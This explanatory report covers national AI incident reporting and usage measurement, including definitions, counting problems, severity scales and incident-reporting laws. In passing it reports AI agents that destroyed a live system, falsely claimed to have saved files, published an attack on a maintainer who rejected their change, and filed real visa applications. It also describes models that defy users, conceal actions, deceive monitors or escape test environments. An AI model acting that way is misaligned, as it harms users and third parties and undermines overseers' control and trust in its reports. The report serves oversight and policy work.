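# AI incident reporting and AI-use tracking as sources of national risk information

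## Why a country needs both incident reports and data on AI use

AI incident reporting means collecting records of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm, such as a chatbot that encouraged a user to self-harm or a coding agent that wiped a company's database. AI-use tracking means measuring who uses AI, how much and for what. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long used incident records to become safer, but the practice is new for AI. A few laws require certain companies to report incidents, and most of what the public knows comes from journalists, researchers and users who post about what went wrong.

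A government reads such records to learn whether a given AI harm is becoming more common, more severe, or only more visible. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent need to know which harms are growing in frequency or severity, based on consultations with 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry and research.

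In July 2026, the Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 cases of AI systems slipping out of their users' control, almost double the June figure. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory collects its cases from users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The count may have risen because AI systems misbehaved more often, because people gave them more work, or because more people posted screenshots. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers incidents from the news automatically. It lists all 300 cases as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

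### The basic terms

Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote the OECD's definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, and they class it as a hazard.

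Other collections define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors compile from submissions and news, counts "near harm" as an incident, so the same close call can be an incident there and a hazard in AIM. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so treating the combined figure as a count of harms would have overstated the number of harms by more than half.

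Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur. Analysts measure exposure in users, conversations, miles driven or tasks that people delegate to an AI agent, depending on the harm. The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the number of chatbot users in a country stays the same, but each user holds twice as many conversations and total harms rise by 50 per cent. Harm per user then rises by 50 per cent, while harm per conversation falls by 25 per cent.

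The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that enter a given record. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way to judge the state or direction of a risk.

### What a count of reports contains

These quantities fit together in a simple identity:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{reporting rate}$$

Exposure times harm per exposure gives the number of harmful events, and the reporting rate is by definition the fraction of those events that reach the record. The identity therefore always holds, provided that all the terms cover the same harm, place and period and that the record contains no duplicates or false entries. Here it is at work on invented numbers:

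| Invented example | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the AI system | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| Harmful events | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Incident reports can triple while harm per use of AI halves. An official who has only the reports, and no data on AI use, will probably conclude that the technology is getting more dangerous.

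Suppose the official now obtains the usage data. Ten reports from 100 million uses and 30 reports from 300 million uses both come to 0.1 per million. The official is no longer alarmed, but would also be wrong to conclude that nothing has changed, because the rate of harm halved while the reporting rate doubled. Usage data account for growth in use but not for changes in the reporting rate. If the reporting rate had stayed constant, even at an unknown level, it would have cancelled out of the comparison between the years. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers when the biases in a source are stable.

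The total number of harmful events rose from 200 to 300. The country suffered more harm from the system even though it became safer per use, and a government may need to act on that increase however it interprets the improvement in safety per use.

Something similar seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses per conversation therefore fell by more than 40 per cent. They found eight matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three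 for 2025.

The estimate also needs some caution. It applies OpenAI's published rates for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market, and the fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's own figures on how often its newer models give undesired answers.

Researchers who don't know how much AI is being used can still check whether greater attention alone explains a rise in reported incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for transcripts and screenshots of AI systems that appeared to defy their users or conceal what they were doing. They found 65 distinct incidents in the first month of their data, which began on 12 October 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended on 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that looked like reports of such behaviour, credible or not, increased only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined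 AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. If the volume of posts is a fair measure of people's readiness to report, greater readiness leaves a roughly threefold increase in incidents unexplained. The measure is rough, since heavier use of AI also produces more posts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that models may have become more prone to such behaviour, that people may have used more agents, or that users may have posted better evidence. They would need a count of the tasks people gave agents each month to separate worse behaviour from heavier use, and their study does not have one.

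The July 2026 figure, from the same think tank, looks odd beside this one. It was "more than 300", about the level of the previous February and March, but also nearly double June's. Either the count had fallen by about half by June, or the think tank counted differently in the two exercises. The two figures do not belong on one trend line until someone establishes which explanation is right.

### Severity

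Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In their example, an explosion at a chemical plant poses a greater risk if many people live nearby. The identity above covers only how often harm happens, so severity has to be accounted for separately.

Suppose each harm in the invented example made its victim miss one day of work in year one and four days in year two. The 200 harms in year one then caused 200 lost days, and the 300 in year two caused 1,200. Harmful events per million uses still halve, from two to one, but lost days per million uses double, from two to four. Whether the system became safer depends on which of these two rates the government cares about.

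A count of incidents hides differences in severity. Among the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, one coding agent destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and another assistant falsely claimed to have saved some files. Each counts as one incident. Most of the harms in their collection were minor or easy to repair, which they attribute to today's agents working mainly with code and data, where backups exist. The same rate of misbehaviour per task would be a far larger risk if the tasks moved into military systems or critical infrastructure. A government would see that shift in data on where people use AI before it appeared in a count of incidents.

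Counting also fails for the most serious harms, because they may not have happened yet. The absence of AI disasters so far could mean that the risk is negligible, or that it is serious but has not yet materialised. Hazards and near misses give a government some evidence of how close serious harms have come to happening. Mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

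### From an event to a decision

Several steps separate a harm from a government's response, and different parties hold the information at each step. In the table, the developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use.

| Step | What happens | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI system contributes to harm | Victim and user; deployer; whoever keeps the system's logs |
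| Detection | Somebody notices the harm and connects it with AI | Users, victims, deployers' staff, developers' automated monitors |
| Report | Somebody tells an outside party | Developers and deployers; victims, journalists and researchers |
| Record | An official or editor enters the case under a definition | Regulators, police and courts; civil-society databases; the OECD |
| Rate | An analyst divides harms by exposure | Developers and deployers, from logs; the statistical office, from surveys |
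| Indicator | An analyst repeats the measurement in the same way | The statistical office or a government risk unit |
| Decision | Somebody restricts, funds, warns or leaves things alone | Ministers and regulators; developers who change a product |

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database, and most cases drop out early. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass that record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Because a case has to pass every filter, small losses multiply. If each filter let through 60 per cent of cases (an invented figure), about 5 per cent would reach the database. At 68 per cent per filter, about 10 per cent would. A modest improvement in awareness at every stage can therefore double the number of reports even if the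 amount of harm stays the same.

Some harms are also more likely than others to pass through the filters. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will very likely enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

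Developers' automated monitors do not detect every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. No single party sees all the signs of harm, either. A chatbot company can count conversations about suicide but may never learn what a user did afterwards, and a coroner investigating a user's death may never see the conversation.

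Information about use is just as scattered. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who holds it along the supply chain. When a language-learning app runs on another firm's model, the app's maker receives the users' data. The company that hosts the model also processes the data, though its customers expect it to respect their privacy. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it could in principle see all of the usage data. But anyone can download a model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it on private hardware, where nobody can easily collect usage data at scale.

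A statistical office can fill part of this gap by surveying people and firms, as the US Census Bureau does with businesses. It can also produce national figures, which global company data often lack. To estimate chatbot use in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues had to start from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers and an outside estimate that about 18 per cent of those users were American.

### Why testing before release is not enough

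Developers test their models before release, and Stein and colleagues observed in 2024 that governments had also focused on gathering information from that stage. A test can at best estimate one term of the identity, harm per exposure, and only under the tester's conditions. It can't show how many people will use the system or what they will use it for.

Even the estimate of harm per exposure may not hold once real people use a system. Users find purposes that nobody tested, attackers look for weaknesses, and adding other software tools can extend what a model can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called monitoring after release "a crucial practice" when it introduced Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), because AI systems vary and behave in unpredictable ways.

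Shaffer Shane and colleagues add a problem specific to AI, which is that a model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Their most serious case came from ordinary use. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package, and when the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

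Records from real use also miss some behaviours. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or feigning good behaviour during training, because neither can happen outside a test or a training run. Governments still depend on laboratory research for evidence of those behaviours.

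## What an incident report records and how incidents are counted

Reports add up to a meaningful total only if they describe the same kind of event, record the same basic facts and count events in the same way. Public collections of AI incidents differ on all of these. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared three collections field by field. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had fields for when each incident began and ended, while the other two gave only the year. An analyst who merged all three could count incidents per year but not per month.

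### Three working definitions

The OECD treats close calls as hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID) counts some of them as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors say "alleged" because they do not rule on whether every claim is true. A system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the editors record near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't.

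The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, another public collection, sets different conditions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it counts a sudden event as an incident if the event becomes public, amounts to something like a loss, disruption or crisis, and caused or could have caused harm. Read strictly, "sudden" would exclude years of biased lending decisions, which the OECD's definition covers because it includes a series of events.

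The table shows how the definitions differ by applying them to an example from Atherton and McGregor and to three variations on it. In the example, a scammer uses AI to clone a voice, and the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in.

| What happens | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim sends the money and a newspaper covers the case | Incident | Incident | Incident |
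| A bank employee stops the transfer and a newspaper covers the case | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Probably an incident (potential harm) |
| A bank employee stops the transfer and nobody makes it public | Hazard | No entry, for lack of a public source | Not an incident |
| Researchers show in a laboratory that a tool could clone voices for scams | Hazard | Issue | Not an incident |

These answers are still open to dispute. The OECD lists psychological harm among its harm types, so an official could call the second case an incident if the victim was badly shaken.

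The choice of definition can change a trend as well as a total. Suppose newspapers cover 100 voice-cloning scams a year, and banks stop 60 of them in the first year and 80 in the second. Incidents fall from 40 to 20 under the OECD's definition but stay at 100 under AIID's. A government would want both counts, because the OECD's shows that fewer people lost money and AIID's shows that scammers tried just as often.

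Comparisons with other industries also need care because the terms differ. The AI Incident Database explains that in aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or death, while an "incident" only raises the risk of an accident. The OECD would therefore classify much of what aviation calls incidents as hazards. Laws such as the EU AI Act add narrower definitions that determine what companies must report.

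### The fields in a report

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's list of fields, intended for both voluntary and mandatory reporting. They gathered 88 candidate fields from AIID, AIM, an OECD portal on product recalls and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that supplied missing detail.

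| Group | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; system name and version; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Quantity of harm; whether somebody used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
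| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which OECD AI principles are at stake |
| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
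| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

A report can satisfy all seven requirements without including when or where the harm happened. That may suit an international collection meant to take submissions from anyone, but a national statistician could not use such a report. Perset and colleagues do allow whoever runs a reporting system to make more of the fields mandatory.

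In the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the body that receives the first report assigns it an identifier, which the reporter quotes in later reports on the same incident. The template asks for the dates on which the incident started, somebody detected it and the system returned to normal. It also asks for the model's name, version and intended use, the parties affected, the type of harm and the suspected causes. For dates and quantities, the reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This is more useful than an optional field, because a blank could mean that the reporter didn't know the answer or didn't bother to give it.

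Neither form has everything a national assessment needs. To divide harms by exposure, an analyst has to match each harm to the use of the same kind of system, in the same country and period. The analyst also has to recognise duplicates, and to notice when a rise in reports comes from a new group of reporters. Those tasks make the following fields indispensable:

| Field | Why a national assessment needs it | OECD framework | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
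|---|---|---|---|
| Incident identifier | To join several reports of one event | Absent | Present |
| Date of the harm | To match harm with AI use in the same period | Optional | Required, but may be "unknown" |
| Country of the harm | To leave out harm that occurred abroad | Optional | Absent |
| System and version | To find the right usage data and notice changes to a product | Optional | Required |
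| Link between AI and harm | To exclude cases where AI played no real part | Required | Required, as suspected causes |
| Type of harm | To avoid adding fraud to injuries | Required | Required |
| Severity and number of people affected | To tell a large event from a small one | Severity required, number optional | Number optional, no severity scale |
| Reporter's role | To detect a change in who is reporting | Required | Required |

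Incident databases need a rule for which date to record. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to use the date of the harmful event or, failing that, the date when harm first occurred. If editors can't establish either, they use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. Reports can appear years after an event, so a collection that used publication dates could show a surge in harm in a year when journalists were only reporting old cases.

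### Recording severity

The OECD's severity field classifies an event as a hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. This single field therefore records both whether harm occurred and how bad it was or could have been. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm and financial loss.

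Scores like these rank incidents but cannot meaningfully be added together. Four incidents with a score of 1 are not necessarily equal to one with a score of 4, and a 3 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Deaths, injuries and money lost can each be totalled in their own units, and the OECD's optional field for the quantity of harm accepts all three. A national record should keep those quantities wherever they exist and use the score for harms that nobody can measure directly.

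Annotators can't always assign a severity level. Two annotators independently assessed each incident in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an early classification of the database's entries. The published labels include 46 incidents of negligible harm, six of severe harm, and 16 marked as unclear or unknown.

### Classifying harms and classifying causes

Incidents can be classified by harm (what happened to the victims) or by cause (why it happened). A ministry that wants to know whether AI is driving up fraud losses needs harm labels, while an engineer trying to stop a system from failing again needs cause labels.

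The best-known harm classification comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Users adapt the categories to their own data. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that intangible harm is hard to classify because nobody can observe it directly, it often depends on social norms, and it is hard to tell whether it occurred or was only possible. Clearer definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate disagreement among the people applying CSET's labels.

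The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme focuses on the causes of incidents. For each incident, annotators record the system's purpose, such as face recognition, the technology it used and the technical fault that produced the harm. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" because news stories rarely give enough detail to settle the cause.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy. The causal taxonomy classifies events by who or what caused them, whether they were intentional and when they arose. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The project designed both for risks in general, and its incident tracker applies them to AIID's entries.

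Each scheme would record different facts about the voice-cloning scam. CSET's framework would record a tangible financial loss if the victim paid. The causal taxonomy would record that a human acted intentionally after the tool's release. Annotators using Goals, Methods and Failures would have little to enter under failures, because the tool worked as designed. This limit, which Paeth and colleagues acknowledge, affects the many AIID cases of malicious use in which nothing malfunctioned.

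MIT's domain taxonomy is only partly a classification of harms, although Sidhu and colleagues class it as one. "Discrimination & toxicity" describes a harm, but "malicious actors & misuse" describes who was at fault. None of the seven domains is financial loss. The largest group shown on the AI Incident Database's page for the taxonomy is malicious use, with 283 incidents. That figure doesn't show how many people lost money, were injured or had their reputations damaged.

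These labels are all limited by how many incidents they cover. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, AIID held more than 750 incidents. Annotators had applied CSET's harm taxonomy to 214 of them and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to 188. Simon Mylius generated the MIT labels automatically, which makes it much easier to keep up with new entries.

### What counts as one incident

In AIID, a report is a source about an event, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' record of the event itself. In 2024 the database had more than 3,000 reports for about 750 incidents, or about four per incident. Counting articles instead of incidents would measure press attention as much as harm.

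*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) added two categories, issues and variants, after a backlog of unsuitable submissions built up. An issue is a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. One example is the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system, a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. A variant is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm.

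Variants exist because one model can fail in the same way many times. If a chatbot has 10 million users a month and gives one in every 100,000 of them advice that leads to harm, a single fault harms 100 people a month. An editor might record one incident and attach the other cases as variants, or might never hear of most of them. Under the current guide, editors may also open a separate incident if treating a case as a variant would hide a distinct actor, place or institutional response. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on editors' judgement about what readers will find useful.

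The opposite problem arises when one record covers many victims. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the families' children went into foster care. AIID counts this as one incident. Paeth and colleagues ask whether each family should count separately, and find the incident's start and end hard to date. The template defines the end date as when the system returned to normal, which would not help much here because a family's losses continue long after an agency switches off the algorithm. AIID also has a single entry for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, although other Tesla crashes have their own entries.

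Incident counts can be a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongly cuts off 1,000 people in one year, and three unrelated systems each wrongly cut off ten people the next. The number of incidents triples, while the number of people harmed falls by 97 per cent.

Atherton and McGregor let editors record a disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable deepfake within it as another, if each is useful to look up separately. This works well for a library of cases, but an analyst who adds up the entries will count the deepfake twice.

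Some harms have no countable victims. Paeth and colleagues discuss a claim that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. AIID accepted the case as an incident. Under the 2026 guide, editors should treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident, so a similar study submitted today might not be counted.

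A national record can handle most counting problems by recording how many people each event harmed, how many separate failures it involved and how long it lasted. Linking each campaign to its parts, and each fault to its repetitions, would let an analyst choose a single level at which to count. For harms spread across a whole society, a government would probably learn more from a survey or a study of the platform than from any count of incidents.

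### One definition or several classifications

Perset and colleagues argue for agreeing on a common framework early, because aligning national systems after countries have built them would be costly. A common framework would also let one country learn from harm in another. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, similarly argue for a single schema because existing databases differ in structure and detail. There is a precedent in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the *Accident/Incident Data Reporting taxonomy*, a common set of definitions for the accident data it receives.

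The argument for having several classifications is that people ask different questions about the same event. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, contend that existing schemes mostly serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the wider public. Their own scheme, built from AIAAIC's cases for general readers, has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. Fixed schemes also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But frequent revision makes it harder to compare incidents across years.

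The two arguments concern different things, so a government can accept both. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a definition fixes legal obligations, so conflicting definitions cause friction between jurisdictions, whereas one record can carry several classifications. For example, if a pilot swerves to avoid a collision and then loses control, ICAO's rules have investigators code the single event under both abrupt manoeuvre and loss of control. The category totals then add up to more than the number of events, which is a problem only if someone uses that sum as a count of events.

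The hardest part of agreeing on a common definition is deciding whether to include near misses. A country can start collecting reports before settling this if it records both completed and foiled scams and marks whether harm occurred in each. It can then produce either the OECD's count or AIID's from the same data.

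## Who must report, what, and how fast

As of early December 2026, the European Union and California require developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents that meet a legal definition. New York and Illinois will begin requiring this at the start of 2027. The US federal government also wants developers to report incidents, but no general federal law requires them to.

| Regime and status | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Published? |
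|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: in effect postponed | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Member states decide | No |
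| California, SB 53: in force | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315: from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | Essentially California's | 72 hours | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In New York, an annual report by the state |
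| US federal key practices: voluntary | Organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, to three federal agencies | Control incident or near miss | None binding | None | Companies decide |
| White House task force: process under design in October 2026 | Developers, to federal officials | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | None in statute | Undecided |

### The European Union

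Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the largest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

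DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

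This is much narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident and leaves out close calls and most minor harms. Read literally, it may leave out a long power cut, since engineers eventually reverse it.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI has signed the full code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code sets a deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms doesn't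 list them separately, which matters for the Hugging Face case below.

The duty has existed since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's reporting template is meant to make reporting less risky for developers. According to act legal's summary, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

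Article 73 would apply to far more companies. It covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. They must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if somebody died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

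Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, this duty applies even when the causal link between an AI system and the harm is indirect. For example, if a system gets a medical analysis wrong and the patient is harmed only after a doctor acts on it, the provider must still report.

Article 73 would be the more useful of the two for a national record of everyday harm, but it is delayed. The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026 but has since postponed them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for a related duty, the assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. That date applies to the systems in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit software. A provider can hardly owe reports on a high-risk system before the rules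 that make it high-risk apply, so governments should probably not expect Article 73 reports about such software until then.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, binds frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the statute limits to four kinds of event:

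- somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

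A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds therefore require physical injury or very large-scale harm, so only the fourth could apply before anyone has suffered.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The public can also report incidents to the office. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary every year.

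The statute requires each report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. It does not require the model's version or the number of people affected.

Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they have more than $500 million in revenue, the law's threshold according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). These larger companies must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They describe risks instead of events, but they give officials regular information about models that the public has never used.

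California's SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe its logic as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do so, while public bodies check the disclosures. They also say that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that both use essentially California's definition, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline therefore would not clearly have applied to any of them.

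### US federal arrangements

Older federal and state laws cover some AI incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leak, and federal statutes add duties for sectors such as health care and finance. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing could still have no clear obligation to disclose it if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and investors lost nothing.

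In autumn 2026 the White House began to fill this gap without new legislation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI). Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. These may well uncover incidents, but they do not in themselves oblige companies to report them.

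In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but it found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. No general statute required developers to report incidents.

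The most precise federal text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), appeared a day after that meeting. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and all ten of its practices are voluntary. It defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must exist to define the scope of the task or to preserve human oversight.

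"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid on a web page, the agencies don't treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that bypasses a restriction on its own initiative can cause a control incident even if nobody outside the company notices.

The same text defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The OECD instead uses the term for an event that almost caused harm. If an agent escaped its test environment but touched nothing outside it, the US agencies would class the escape as a control incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard at most.

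The agencies have not been entirely consistent about what counts as a control incident. The NSA (2026) described control incidents in its press release as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the practices include incidents that affect no external party. A company that relied on the press release would report fewer events.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices also advise companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to all three agencies. The guidance leaves a common severity score for later, so for now each company grades the severity of its own events.

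NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notification of a designated government body. So far, the federal government has something closer to knowledge exchange than to incident reporting.

### Other countries

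Few countries have anything comparable. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of 24 countries for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. One of its 22 indicators of readiness for advanced AI was whether a country had mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements. The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026, so it predates the US key practices and could have missed confidential channels.

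Qiao and colleagues found the clearest gaps in three areas: reporting and sharing incidents, responding to emergencies and improving afterwards, and exchanging information across borders. A country can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

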